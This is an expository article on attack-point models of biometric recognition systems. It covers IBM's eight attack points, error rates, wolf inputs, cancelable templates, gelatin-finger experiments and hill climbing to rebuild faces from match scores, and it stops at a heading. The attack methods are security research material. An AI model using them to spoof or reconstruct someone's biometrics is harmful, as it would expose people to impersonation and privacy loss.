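# Attack-point models of biometric recognition systems and their relation to machine learning threat models

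## How a biometric recognition system works

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodily or behavioural traits, such as fingerprints, faces, irises, voices and signatures. It replaces or supplements passwords and identity cards at border crossings, in banks and on mobile phones. Around 2001, researchers at IBM listed eight attack points in such systems, which are components, or connections between components, where an attacker can interfere. They range from the sensor, where an attacker can present a fake finger, to the final decision, which an attacker can override.

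Most taxonomies of attacks on machine learning came after the IBM list. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers who study attacks on these programs usually start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Several of their taxonomies, including the one from the US standards agency NIST (2025), also sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, much as the IBM list does. This resemblance raises the questions of how much of the later work the IBM list already covered and whether it influenced any of it. The two questions need different evidence, because two lists can be similar even if the writers of the second never saw the first. Answering either requires knowing what happens at each point of a biometric system, which is easiest to see by following one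 fingerprint through it.

### One fingerprint, from sensor to decision

*Biometric Template Security* (Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar, 2008) divides a generic biometric system into five parts: a sensor, a feature extractor, a template database, a matcher and a decision module.

The sensor produces an image. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), an introduction to the field from IBM's research division, describes the oldest inkless method of capturing a fingerprint. The finger touches one side of a prism, and a camera records the reflected light as a digital image of about a square inch of skin at 500 dots per inch. Sensors on a chip, which measure differences in electric charge between ridges and valleys, cover only about half an inch by half an inch, so two touches of the same finger may show largely different patches of skin. Skin also stretches, so each press distorts the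 ridges differently, and a computer cannot just lay one image on top of another and check whether they coincide.

The feature extractor turns the fingerprint image into a compact description by discarding most of the picture. It first estimates the direction of the ridges around each pixel. It uses those directions to tune filters that sharpen the ridges and separate them from the background, then thins each ridge to a line. Next, it looks for minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and removes false ones caused by dirt, cuts or the processing itself. The result is a list of points, each with two coordinates and a ridge direction: {(x₁, y₁, θ₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ, θₖ)}. Many systems do not record whether a point is an ending or a split, because pressing the finger harder can turn one into the other.

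The matcher compares this list with a template, the stored description of an enrolled person's trait, and returns a match score, which measures how similar the two are. They rarely match perfectly. Jain and colleagues show two impressions of the same finger from different days, with 33 minutiae in the first, 26 in the second and only 16 in common. A typed password, by contrast, either equals the stored one or does not. According to Bolle and colleagues, biometrics differ fundamentally from other proofs of identity because a biometric match is a matter of degree, which makes errors unavoidable. The decision module compares the score with a threshold and sends a yes or no to the application, such as a door lock or a cash machine.

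Templates enter the database at enrollment, when a person provides a finger and an identity. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) gives the standard account, in which a human supervisor is present. The system extracts the features in the same way as it will in later use and stores them under that identity. The database may be on a central server, or each person may carry their own template on a smart card.

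After enrollment, the system can work in two modes. In verification, the user claims an identity, for example by inserting a card, and the system compares the new print with that person's template or templates. In identification, the user presents only a finger, and the system searches the whole database for the most likely candidates. Authorities can also search a list of unwanted people, which Bolle and colleagues call screening, and a traveller passes if the search finds no match. A wanted person at a border therefore wants a low score against their own template, whereas an impostor at a cash machine wants a high score against someone else's.

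### Match scores and the threshold

Scores from the correct finger tend to be high and scores from wrong fingers low, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold inside the overlap will accept some impostors and reject some genuine users. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of genuine users' attempts that it accepts. The false reject rate is 100% minus the GAR.

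Suppose a tester makes 10,000 comparisons between prints of different people and 1,000 between prints of the same finger, on a system with scores from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, the system accepts 10 of the 10,000 impostor comparisons, so the FAR is 0.1%. It accepts 960 of the 1,000 genuine comparisons, so the GAR is 96%. The table compares these invented figures with the results at two other thresholds for the same scores.

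| Threshold | Impostor comparisons accepted (of 10,000) | FAR | Genuine comparisons accepted (of 1,000) | GAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 2% | 990 | 99% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1% | 960 | 96% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.01% | 900 | 90% |

A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more rightful users. At the lowest threshold the system accepts everybody, which Bolle and colleagues compare to access to a church, and at the highest it accepts nobody. Engineers plot the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic curve, and choose a point on it according to whether security or convenience matters more. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, so reducing both takes a better matcher or better images. If the curves of two matchers cross, one matcher is better where security matters more, as in a bank vault,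 and the other where convenience does, as in a canteen.

A draft of NIST's identity guidelines tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's trade-press report *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Unlike the FAR, which is calculated over whole attempts, the false match rate is calculated over single comparisons. In the invented example, the change corresponds to moving from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, which would add 60 rejections per 1,000 genuine comparisons.

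Error rates this low take many comparisons to measure. Bolle and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that establishing an error rate of one in X takes about 30X comparisons, so the tester in the example should have made about 30,000 impostor comparisons before quoting 0.1%. Even a low FAR can produce several false matches in identification. Searching 10,000 templates requires 10,000 comparisons, so at a FAR of 0.1% per comparison, someone not enrolled in the database would match about ten people in it.

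### Impostors who make no effort

The impostor comparisons in a test of this kind usually come from a collection of stored prints. If the collection holds four impressions from each of 100 fingers, it yields 600 pairs from the same finger and 79,200 pairs from different fingers, and the matcher compares every pair. The different-finger pairs represent only zero-effort impostors, people who claim another identity but present their own trait unaltered.

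Signature verification, which has long dealt with forgery, had a finer scale. Bolle and colleagues list its grades of forger, from zero-effort through home-improved and over-the-shoulder to professional, and note that no other biometric had a clear definition of how sophisticated an impersonator was. Jain and colleagues use a simpler division between intrinsic failure and adversary attacks. Intrinsic failure happens because two people's features are too alike or the technology is too coarse. It requires no malicious intent, although they note that it is also called a zero-effort attack. An adversary attack is deliberate, and its success depends on loopholes in the design and on the attacker's resources.

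Testing standards separate ordinary recognition errors from deliberate attacks. The international standard for biometric performance testing, ISO/IEC (2021), excludes error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert a system. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), whose revision history records a similar separation. In April 2017 the editors replaced the term "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt". A month later they added separate test procedures for detecting presentation attacks, in which someone presents a fake finger or another object to the sensor to interfere with the system.

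The separation makes sense because a deliberate attacker can succeed far more often than a FAR of 0.1% suggests. One way is to choose a victim whose template is unusually easy to match. Biometrics researchers call such people lambs, and Bolle and colleagues warn that an impostor who picks the right lamb will succeed much more often than average. Another way is to present a copy of the victim's finger. If the sensor does not detect the fake and the copy reproduces the victim's minutiae, its scores will resemble genuine scores, so the GAR is a better guide to the attacker's chances than the FAR.

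Requiring a second finger lowers the false accept rate (FAR) for strangers who present their own fingers, but that rate does not measure the risk from someone who has copies of both enrolled fingers. Suppose a system requires both index fingers, each with a FAR of 0.1% and a genuine accept rate (GAR) of 96%. If errors on the two fingers are independent, the combined FAR is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and the combined GAR falls to about 92%.

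Some flaws do not show up in the FAR. Jain and colleagues describe a hypothetical matcher that wrongly accepts whenever it receives one particular input value. Real fingers almost never produce that value, so ordinary use and testing would not reveal the flaw, but an attacker who knew about it could get in every time.

### What the system learns from data

NIST divides the work of a predictive machine learning system into a training stage and a deployment stage. In the most familiar form of training, an algorithm receives examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs with names, and adjusts the model to minimize a numerical measure of its errors. In deployment, the finished model produces answers for new inputs. Russu explains that the main advantage of learning is generalization, the ability to correctly classify samples that were not among the training examples. But learning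 also gives an attacker another target, because anyone who can tamper with the examples can affect the model.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. A poisoning attack corrupts the data a system uses to learn or update a model or template. A privacy attack uses a system's responses to recover confidential data, such as training examples or stored templates. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and the other two in deployment.

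A fingerprint system of 2001 only partly fit this description. Human experts had long ago chosen ridge endings and splits as the features to look for, and programmers wrote the steps for finding them. The best-known iris system also used human-designed features. It described the texture of the iris with a standard family of mathematical filters, and its matcher counted the positions where two of the resulting codes differed. Hand geometry systems measured the lengths and widths of fingers.

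Face and voice recognition depended much more on data. In the eigenface method, which Bolle and colleagues credit with a burst of research on face recognition, the computer uses a set of training photographs to calculate a small number of composite images (the eigenvectors of the set's covariance matrix), then describes any new face as a weighted sum of those images. Different training photographs would therefore change the description of every face. Speaker verification systems trained a statistical model of each enrolled voice and commonly a second one, the "world model", on the pooled speech of many other people. When a system used both, a recording had to fit the enrolled voice's model better than the world model.

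Bolle and colleagues use the word "training" both for enrollment, in which the system acquires its description of one person, and for tuning, in which engineers use sample data to set the system's threshold. They add that password systems have nothing that corresponds to training data. Enrollment is thus a small training stage that is repeated for each new user. Some systems extend it by revising a template with samples they accept during use, which is called template self-update.

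When the IBM researchers drew up their list, the feature extractor in a fingerprint reader was mostly ordinary software, and an attacker who wanted to control its output would think first of replacing the program. In face recognition, the extractor is now typically a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers train on big collections of labelled faces. An attacker can leave a trained extractor's program alone and manipulate the data that goes into it, either during training or in use.

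## The eight attack points, 1999 to 2002

Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle, of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, published their list of attack points in 2001. They issued a research report, *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001), in March, followed that year by a conference paper, *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001), and an article in the *IBM Systems Journal*, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001). They returned to the subject in 2002 with *Biometric perils and patches* (Ratha, Bolle and Connell, 2002), in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. They had also written a four-page paper on secure biometric authentication for the AutoID conference in October 1999. That paper may already have contained some form of the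 list, so the idea may predate 2001.

In the March report, Ratha and colleagues single out "unattended remote applications such as e-commerce" as a setting where a biometric system must withstand attack. They begin with the faults of passwords and PINs. An onlooker who sees someone type a PIN gains full access to whatever it protects. A user can also lend a password to a colleague, so the system cannot establish who used it, and the account holder can later deny having made a transaction. Encryption hides a credit card number on its way across the web, but it does not show that the card's owner typed it. A fingerprint would tie the purchase more firmly to a person.

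But online shopping also removes supervision. At a staffed counter, someone might notice a customer with a rubber fingertip, and the equipment belongs to the operator. Bolle and colleagues point out in *Biometrics 101* that a remote attacker may have time for many attempts before anyone notices, and may even be able to open the device. The sensor, its cable and perhaps the feature extraction software are in the attacker's home. The designer therefore has to consider what an attacker could do at every step after the sensor, as well as what they could put on it.

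### Four modules and four channels

The IBM researchers treated a biometric system as four modules: a sensor, a feature extractor, a matcher and a template database. They placed the decision to accept or reject inside the matcher, whereas Jain and colleagues later made it a separate module. Points 1, 3, 5 and 6 are attacks on the four modules, and points 2, 4, 7 and 8 are attacks on the channels that connect the modules to one another and to the application. Cryptography can protect the data on a channel, but it does little against a corrupted module, because a corrupted matcher can send a false result over a secure channel.

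**Point 1** is a fake trait at the sensor. An attacker with no more access than an ordinary customer can be accepted as the victim by presenting a good enough copy of the victim's trait, such as an artificial finger, a mask or a recording. Bolle and colleagues also include coercion, as when a robber forces someone to use a cash machine at gunpoint, and disguise, which helps a wanted person avoid a match. They expected that an attacker with enough money could imitate any biometric except perhaps DNA. As defenses, they proposed scanners that reject dead or fake fingers, as some scanners already did, and systems that check several traits at once. They considered research on detecting fakes insufficient, and experiments with gelatin fingers in 2002 supported that judgment.

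**Point 2** is a replayed signal. The attacker needs access to the channel between the sensor and the feature extractor, and sends the victim's stored fingerprint image or voice recording through it. This attack needs no artificial finger, and a fake-finger detector in the sensor cannot stop it.

The main defense was challenge and response, in which the system requests something that an old recording cannot contain. A voice system can prompt the speaker to read a new phrase each time, although Bolle and colleagues already warned that advances in trainable speech algorithms were giving attackers the tools to defeat this. For fingerprints, they describe a sensor with its own processor that responds to a new challenge at each transaction, for example by reporting the brightness of a few randomly chosen pixels in the image just captured. A response recorded from an earlier transaction would then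 be wrong. However, an attacker who knew how to calculate the response could do so for a stolen image, so the sensor has to keep part of the calculation secret.

They also recommended data hiding, which the three IBM researchers had covered in a separate paper in 2000. This technique embeds a short message in the compressed fingerprint image. If the server issues a new message for each transaction, it can reject any image that carries an old one.

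At **point 3**, the attacker overrides the feature extractor. To do this, the attacker must get a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a legitimate one, into the extraction software. The extractor then discards the real finger's features and outputs a set the attacker chose in advance. Bolle and colleagues note that it might do so only at a given time or under a specific condition, in which case the system would pass any test run at another time or under other conditions. They offer no specifically biometric remedy, so only the ordinary methods of protecting software remain.

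**Point 4** is a substituted set of features. The attacker must reach the channel between the feature extractor and the matcher and know the data format, for example how the system encodes a list of minutiae. The attacker can then send an invented list without producing an image. This is difficult if both modules run inside one machine. Bolle and colleagues call the threat "very real" when the minutiae travel to a remote matcher, as they may when the template is on a smart card. They recommend challenge and response here too, since an attacker can record and resend encrypted data without being able to read it.

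**Point 5** is an overridden matcher. A Trojan horse makes it produce whatever score the attacker wants. A high score lets in an impostor, and a low one hides a wanted person or locks out a rightful user. As with the extractor, the defenses are general computer security measures. A matcher in a guarded server room is harder to replace than one on a customer's computer.

At **point 6**, the attacker alters a stored template. This requires permission to write to the database, or a way to bypass the permission check, and again requires knowing the data format. An attacker who replaces the victim's template with their own can then use their own finger, and every other module will work correctly. Damaging the template locks the victim out. Bolle and colleagues thought that traditional technology could secure the stored data, whether in one database or on many smart cards. Smart cards avoid a central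 collection of templates, but an attacker who has a card has ample time to tamper with it.

At **point 7**, the attacker intercepts the victim's template on its way from the database to the matcher and swaps it for another. For that transaction, the result is the same as at point 6, but the stored template stays intact, so inspecting the database afterwards would reveal nothing wrong. The defense is to protect the channel so that the matcher can check where the template came from and whether anyone has changed it.

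**Point 8** is an overridden decision. The attacker must reach the matcher's output, and changes a no to a yes, or a low score to a high one if the application makes the final decision. The earlier steps and the quality of the biometric then no longer matter. Bolle and colleagues describe this vulnerability as often overlooked. They also observe that some overrides are deliberately built in. A fingerprint system needs an operator who can admit people without fingers, and nothing inside the system can prevent that operator from helping an impostor.

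Bolle and colleagues considered the greatest of these threats to be the presentation of fake or previously acquired biometrics, either physically or electronically. This threat covers points 1 and 2, where biometric systems differ most from password systems. A Trojan horse or a falsified record can defeat either kind of system, but a password system does not need to check that its input comes from a living body.

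### Enrollment and the longer list of June 2002

Chapter 13 of *Biometrics 101* places the attacks in what Bolle and colleagues call a pattern recognition model. It has four stages: acquisition of the sample, conversion into a digital representation, matching (which includes the decision), and the application that the system protects. The model also includes enrollment and the database. They count eleven attack points, of which only points 1 to 5 and point 7 match the 2001 numbering. A later author's "attack point 6" may therefore mean a falsified template or an overridden decision, depending on which list the author used.

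| Where the attacker interferes | Module or channel | Number in the 2001 list | Number in *Biometrics 101* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Module | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor to feature extractor | Channel | 2 | 2 |
| Feature extractor | Module | 3 | 3 |
| Feature extractor to matcher | Channel | 4 | 4 |
| Matcher | Module | 5 | 5 |
| Template database | Module | 6 | 10 |
| Database to matcher | Channel | 7 | 7 |
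| Matcher to application | Channel | 8 | 6 |
| Enrollment center | Module | none | 8 |
| Probably enrollment to database | Channel | none | 9 |
| Application | Module | none | 11 |

The entry for point 9 is uncertain because the original text describes that point in almost the same words as point 7, as an attack on data going from the database to the matcher. Point 9 falls between the enrollment center and the database in the numbering, which suggests that the authors meant the channel that carries new templates into storage.

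They group points 2 to 5 as front-end attacks, because the front end turns the signal into features and compares them with a template. Points 7 to 10 are back-end attacks on the database, the enrollment center and their connections. The fake trait at the sensor, the overridden decision and the application are in neither group.

The most important addition is enrollment. An enrollment center has its own sensor and feature extractor, so Bolle and colleagues consider it open to the same attacks as points 1 to 6. It also has a weakness of its own, because an attacker who colludes with the supervisor can easily enroll under an invented or stolen identity. The system then treats the attacker as a genuine user, and better sensors and matchers only make it recognize the attacker more reliably. Bolle and colleagues conclude that enrollment needs to be more secure than everyday use, with trusted and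 competent supervision.

Because enrollment is a small training stage, this addition also brings the list closer to later work on attacks against training. Bolle and colleagues name the quality of the training data used to optimize the matcher as one factor in its accuracy, but none of their eleven points is an attack on that data. Such an attack can affect more people than tampering with an enrollment, which changes the description of one person. In an eigenface system, for example, tampering with the training photographs changes the description of every face.

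The chapter also uses the phrase "privacy attacks" when discussing the database. The phrase refers to breaches of the confidentiality of the member list, not specifically to the recovery of data from a system's responses. A short section on other attacks quotes a definition of hill climbing, in which an attacker keeps adjusting the input until the score is high enough, and compares it to brute force.

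By this time the reason for the work had partly changed. The abstract of *Biometrics 101* attributes the recent interest in biometrics to the threat of terrorism, as does *Biometrics break-ins and band-aids* (2003), a later paper from IBM. This affected which attacks were discussed. For example, Bolle and colleagues count removing a known terrorist from a screening list as an attack on the database.

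### The odds of guessing a fingerprint

An attacker can guess at points 2 and 4. Ratha, Connell and Bolle calculated how likely a random guess was to succeed, to compare a fingerprint with a password. The calculation is less direct for a fingerprint because it has to allow for inexact matches. In *Wolf Attack Probability*, Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007) restate and then criticize the IBM method.

The method divides a fingerprint image of 300 by 300 pixels into squares of 15 by 15 pixels, which gives K = 400 possible sites for a minutia. At each site the ridge can point in one of d = 4 directions. The template has N = 40 minutiae, and the attacker submits 40 random ones. A submitted minutia counts as a match if both its site and its direction agree with one in the template. The probability of this is approximately

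p = N / ((K − N + 1) × d) = 40 / (361 × 4) ≈ 0.028

This is slightly generous to the attacker. It is the chance that the last of the 40 guesses matches after all the others have failed, when there are fewer sites left to choose from, and the method applies it to every guess. If the system requires at least m matching minutiae, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a very lopsided coin:

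P = Σ C(N, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = m to t = N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t of the N guesses match. A random submission gets about one match out of 40 on average, so it is very unlikely to reach a threshold of 10, 15 or 25.

Une and colleagues object that the method fixes the number of minutiae the attacker presents. The matching algorithm allows an attacker to submit 400 minutiae, one at every site. Every minutia in the template is then certain to match in site, so the attacker has to guess only its direction, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Such an input is called a "wolf", a term from speaker recognition for someone whose voice matches many other people's. The table compares the two attacks' odds of success, calculated from the formulas in their paper.

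| Matches required | 40 random minutiae | 400 minutiae, one at every site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9.5 million | 56% |
| 15 | 1 in 11 trillion | 5.4% |
| 25 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 1.7 million |

For a threshold of 25, Une and colleagues give the IBM result as about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴, which is larger than the value in the table. The formula gives about 2⁻⁹⁵. The published figure matches the result of a common shortcut that replaces C(40, 25) with 40²⁵/25!. With either figure, a guess has almost no chance of success, and the wolf greatly improves the attacker's odds.

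A threshold of 25 would also be impractical for many genuine users. The two impressions of one finger that Jain and colleagues compared shared only 16 minutiae, so a system with that threshold would have rejected the finger's owner. A threshold of 15 would have accepted the owner, but it would also have accepted the wolf in about one in 18 attempts.

The IBM researchers had anticipated this attack. They remarked that a system could easily detect and reject a print with far too many minutiae, and Bolle and colleagues mentioned a print with hundreds of minutiae again in 2002. Une and colleagues replied that an evaluation should first measure the algorithm without extra safeguards. A limit on the number of minutiae is a simple and effective defense, but the original estimate is valid only for a system that has one.

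Une and colleagues propose measuring the success rate of the best single input across all templates, which they call the wolf attack probability. The false accept rate (FAR) averages over ordinary human samples, so it can never be higher than this figure and may be far lower. They found an extreme case in a published finger-vein matching algorithm. The algorithm labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image of only ambiguous pixels therefore has no mismatches with anyone, and the algorithm accepts it at any threshold. Jain and colleagues had described this flaw hypothetically, as a matcher that always accepts one particular input. Une and colleagues did not find an image that would produce this result through the complete system, with its feature extractor, so an attacker might have to insert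 the features directly at point 4.

### More users, more false matches

Random minutiae are also poor guesses, because real fingerprints do not look like random dots. An attacker with a large collection of other people's prints would do much better. Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, put the false match rate (FMR) of widely used commercial systems at around one in a million. At that rate, an attacker trying one real print after another against a single template would need about a million attempts on average. Durbet and colleagues add that programs for generating realistic synthetic fingerprints and faces have made it easier to obtain samples to try.

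The IBM estimate is for one template. In identification, an attacker who does not care whom they impersonate can succeed by matching any enrolled user. If N is now the number of enrolled users, the probability that one input matches at least one user is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, assuming that the comparisons are independent. Durbet and colleagues show that the median number of attempts before the first success is then about 0.69 / (N × FMR). With an FMR of one in a million, that is roughly 690,000 attempts against one user, 69,000 against ten and 690 against a thousand. They write that security drops below 10 bits, or about 1,000 attempts, with more than ten users, but by their formula this happens at nearly 700 users.

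In verification the attacker must also claim an identity, so each comparison takes a separate attempt. The attacker can still make one guess on each of many accounts, so that no account reaches its attempt limit and locks.

Two users can also match each other by accident. Durbet and colleagues compare this to the birthday problem, the well-known result that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people: N users form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability of at least one false match among them is approximately

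1 − (1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2)

At an FMR of one in a million, this probability reaches 50% at about 1,180 users. The paper puts the number at about 100, but 100 users form only 4,950 pairs, for which the formula gives a 0.5% chance of a false match. The larger conclusion still follows from the formula. To keep the probability below 50% for a billion people, a system would need an FMR of about 10⁻¹⁸, and the paper cites about 10⁻⁹ as the best so far.

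They also calculate that a system for a billion users would need an FMR of 10⁻⁴⁵ to meet the 128-bit standard that cryptographers use. That standard is too strict for a cash machine that keeps the card after three failures. It is more relevant when an attacker has stolen a protected database and can test unlimited guesses on their own computers.

### Cancelable biometrics

The eight attack points mostly concern ways of putting false data into a system, but a thief can also copy a template and use the stolen data at points 2 and 4, in the same system or in another. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but a person whose fingerprint data leaks can only switch to one of nine other fingers, and a person whose face data leaks has no replacement. A leak does more harm if the person has enrolled the same trait for a building, a computer and a bank account, because a leak from one affects all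 of them.

The IBM researchers' solution was to store a deliberately distorted version of the trait, which can be replaced. In a 2000 patent application, *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, Bolle, Connell and Ratha call this a cancelable biometric. The system applies the same distortion at enrollment and at every later use, and compares the distorted versions. If a template leaks, the operator cancels it and enrolls the person again with a new distortion. Different organizations use different distortions, so their templates of the same person do not match.

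The distortion must be repeatable, so that two captures of the same finger still resemble each other afterwards. It should also be non-invertible, meaning that nobody can calculate the original from the result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system folds a fingerprint image 300 pixels wide down the middle and records only how far each minutia is from the fold. Minutiae at positions 100 and 200 both become 50. The same finger always gives the same distances, but a thief who steals 40 of them cannot tell which side each minutia came from, and faces 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible originals. This fold would be too weak in practice, because a thief with a second template from a system that folds elsewhere could resolve most of the ambiguity. The patent's more complicated distortions include rearranging the cells of a grid laid over the print, applying non-invertible functions to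 both coordinates, and scrambling the frequencies of a voice.

Encrypting templates does not fully substitute for making them cancelable, because a conventional system has to decrypt a template to compare it, which makes the true biometric available on the server. A cancelable system compares the distorted versions directly. It can distort either the image or the extracted features. In Bolle and colleagues' patent, the distorted version keeps the format of the original, so an operator who distorts the image can keep using an existing feature extractor.

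The method has drawbacks. The system must first align each finger or face to a standard position so that the distortion affects the same parts each time, and any alignment error makes genuine users harder to recognize. A thief who knows the distortion might also construct a false input that produces the stolen template, and could use it until the operator cancels that template. Durbet and colleagues therefore insist that the distortion depend on a replaceable secret for each user, such as a password, and that the user's own device apply the distortion before sending anything.

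Cancelable biometrics do not prevent attacks at point 1. If the attacker makes a good copy of the finger, for instance from a print on a glass, the system will distort the copy in the same way as the original and accept it. Canceling the template does not help, because the attacker can present the same copy after the victim has enrolled again.

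## Experiments at the sensor, the matcher and the template store, 1998 to 2008

The eight-point list shows where someone can attack a biometric system, but not how often the attack will work. Between 1998 and 2008, university researchers and two computer magazines tried several of the attacks and reported the results. Many of the early tests used fake fingers. An attacker who uses one at the sensor needs no knowledge of the system's software and leaves no network address behind. Uludag (2006) points out in *Secure Biometric Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michigan State University, that encryption and digital signatures cannot stop a fake finger because it enters the system before there is any digital data to protect.

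### Fake fingers, faces and irises

*Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences* (Roberts, 2006) reports that in 1998 the magazine *Network Computing* found four of six fingerprint devices vulnerable to fake fingers. In 2000, the Dutch researchers van der Putte and Keuning tested six sensors, some optical and some on a chip. Five accepted a fake on the first attempt and the sixth on the second. Some manufacturers said their sensors could recognize a real finger by its temperature, conductivity or heartbeat. Van der Putte and Keuning replied that a sensor has to work in hot summers and cold winters, so it must accept a wide range of readings, and a fake can fall within that range.

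In the best-known test, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues at Yokohama National University tried gelatin fingers on 11 commercial systems (*Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, 2002). According to Uludag's summary, the systems accepted the copies in 68% to 100% of attempts when the finger's owner had helped to make them, and in more than 67% when the owner had not. These rates are closer to a typical genuine accept rate (GAR) than to a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%.

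All 11 systems also allowed the testers to enroll a gelatin finger. A person who enrolls a fake can lend it to others, and the system will then recognize all of them as the same user.

Matsumoto and colleagues complained that manufacturers usually did not say whether their products could resist artificial fingers. In a May 2002 news story circulated on the mailing list Information Security News, Vance Bjorn of the manufacturer Digital Persona responded that the result was no great surprise, except for the claim that the attack was easy. He called it "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment" and said manufacturers had many possible countermeasures.

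The German magazine *c't* extended the tests to other traits in 2002. eWeek's *Body Check*, an English version of the article, covers 11 products from that year's CeBIT trade fair. Six used capacitive (charge-measuring) fingerprint scanners, and the others included face and iris recognition systems. According to Roberts, the testers deceived face recognition with a video of the user and iris scanners with a high-resolution photograph. He gives no success rates, so it is unclear from his account how reliably these attacks worked. The testers also tried to extract biometric data from the USB connection between sensor and computer (point 2).

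The main countermeasure was liveness detection, which tests whether the object on the sensor is part of a living person. In one early study, which Uludag describes, Derakhshani and colleagues looked for signs of perspiration in five-second fingerprint videos from an ordinary capacitive sensor. They used 18 sets of recordings each from living fingers, cadaver fingers and fingers made of play dough. A neural network learned to tell the living fingers from the rest, so the liveness detector was a learned component even where the fingerprint matcher was not. The better of their two methods had an equal error rate of nearly 10%, meaning it accepted about one in ten of the non-living fingers and rejected about one in ten of the living ones.

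In December 2005, researchers at Clarkson University reported a larger improvement. Roberts writes that fingerprint readers accepted 90% of the researchers' false samples, which included cadaver fingers and fakes made of plastic, gelatin and modeling compounds. With liveness detection, the rate fell below 10%. He does not give the number of samples, so it is unclear how precise these percentages are.

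Even if a system accepted only 10% of fakes, an attacker would have much better odds than a stranger. If attempts are independent, at least one of three would succeed 27% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a stranger at a FAR of 0.1%. Real attempts may not be independent, because a fake that fails once may fail every time. Later devices remained vulnerable. Cisco Talos' *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing* gives an average success rate of about 80% on the sensors that its testers bypassed at least once.

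### How hill climbing works

Hill climbing, unlike making a fake finger, does not require a copy of the victim's fingerprint. The attacker starts with an arbitrary input, makes a small change, submits the result and reads the match score. The attacker keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. Repeating this can eventually produce an input that the system accepts. In *Biometric System Security*, Adler credits the idea to Soutar and colleagues, who published it in 1999.

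In a simplified example, a template consists of three numbers from 0 to 9, and the victim's is (6, 2, 7). The matcher adds up the differences between the submitted numbers and the template, then subtracts the total from 20 to get a score. It accepts any score of 18 or more. The attacker knows neither the template nor the threshold, and starts with (4, 4, 4).

| Attempt | Numbers submitted | Score | What the attacker does |
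|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4, 4) | 13 | Uses this as the starting point |
| 2 | (5, 4, 4) | 14 | Keeps the change |
| 3 | (5, 5, 4) | 13 | Undoes the change |
| 4 | (5, 3, 4) | 15 | Keeps the change |
| 5 | (5, 3, 5) | 16 | Keeps the change |
| 6 | (5, 3, 6) | 17 | Keeps the change |
| 7 | (6, 3, 6) | 18 | Gains access |

Only 25 of the 1,000 possible inputs score 18 or more, so an attacker guessing at random would need about 40 attempts on average, while hill climbing took seven. If the system had answered only yes or no, the first six answers would all have been no, and the attacker would not have known which changes to keep. The successful input differs from the template in two of its three numbers, since it only has to be close enough to pass the threshold.

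With a real biometric system, the changes are hard to choose. Adler reports that altering random pixels in an image does not work. The changes have to be biometrically reasonable, so that each new input still resembles a face or a fingerprint.

### Faces rebuilt from match scores

Andy Adler, then at the University of Ottawa, applied hill climbing to face recognition. In *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates* (2003), he assumes that the attacker can submit any image for comparison with a chosen person's record and read the score, but has no access to the person's photograph or template. His program first tries a set of unrelated faces and selects the one with the highest score. It then adds or subtracts small amounts of the composite images used in the eigenface method and keeps the changes that improve the score.

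In a conference paper from the same year, Adler (2003) tested three commercial face recognition algorithms with ten different starting images. The score typically stopped rising after about 4,000 rounds. In every case, the final image passed as the target at a FAR of 0.1%. The starting faces came from a different database from the targets, so the attacker did not need pictures of similar people.

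Submitting photographs of other people could be quicker than hill climbing. At a FAR of 0.1%, an attacker would need about 1,000 photographs on average, while Adler's program, which tried six adjustments per round, would need about 24,000 comparisons for 4,000 rounds. But a photograph that matches by accident reveals little about the target's appearance, whereas Adler's program produced a recognizable likeness. The eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth moved toward those of the target, while the hair, ears and lower face hardly changed, probably because the templates did not record them. Averaging the results from all ten starting images produced a blurred face that looked younger than the target, but Adler found the resemblance surprisingly good.

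This made the attack a threat to privacy as well as to access control. Adler gave the example of an agency that is allowed to compare its own records with a database of wanted persons, and could use the scores to reconstruct the faces in that database. Encrypting the templates would not prevent this, because the system still performs the comparison and returns the score. He concluded that organizations should treat scores as identifiable personal data and withhold them from untrusted parties. Researchers later demonstrated a similar attack, called model inversion, on machine learning models.

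### Fingerprint accounts

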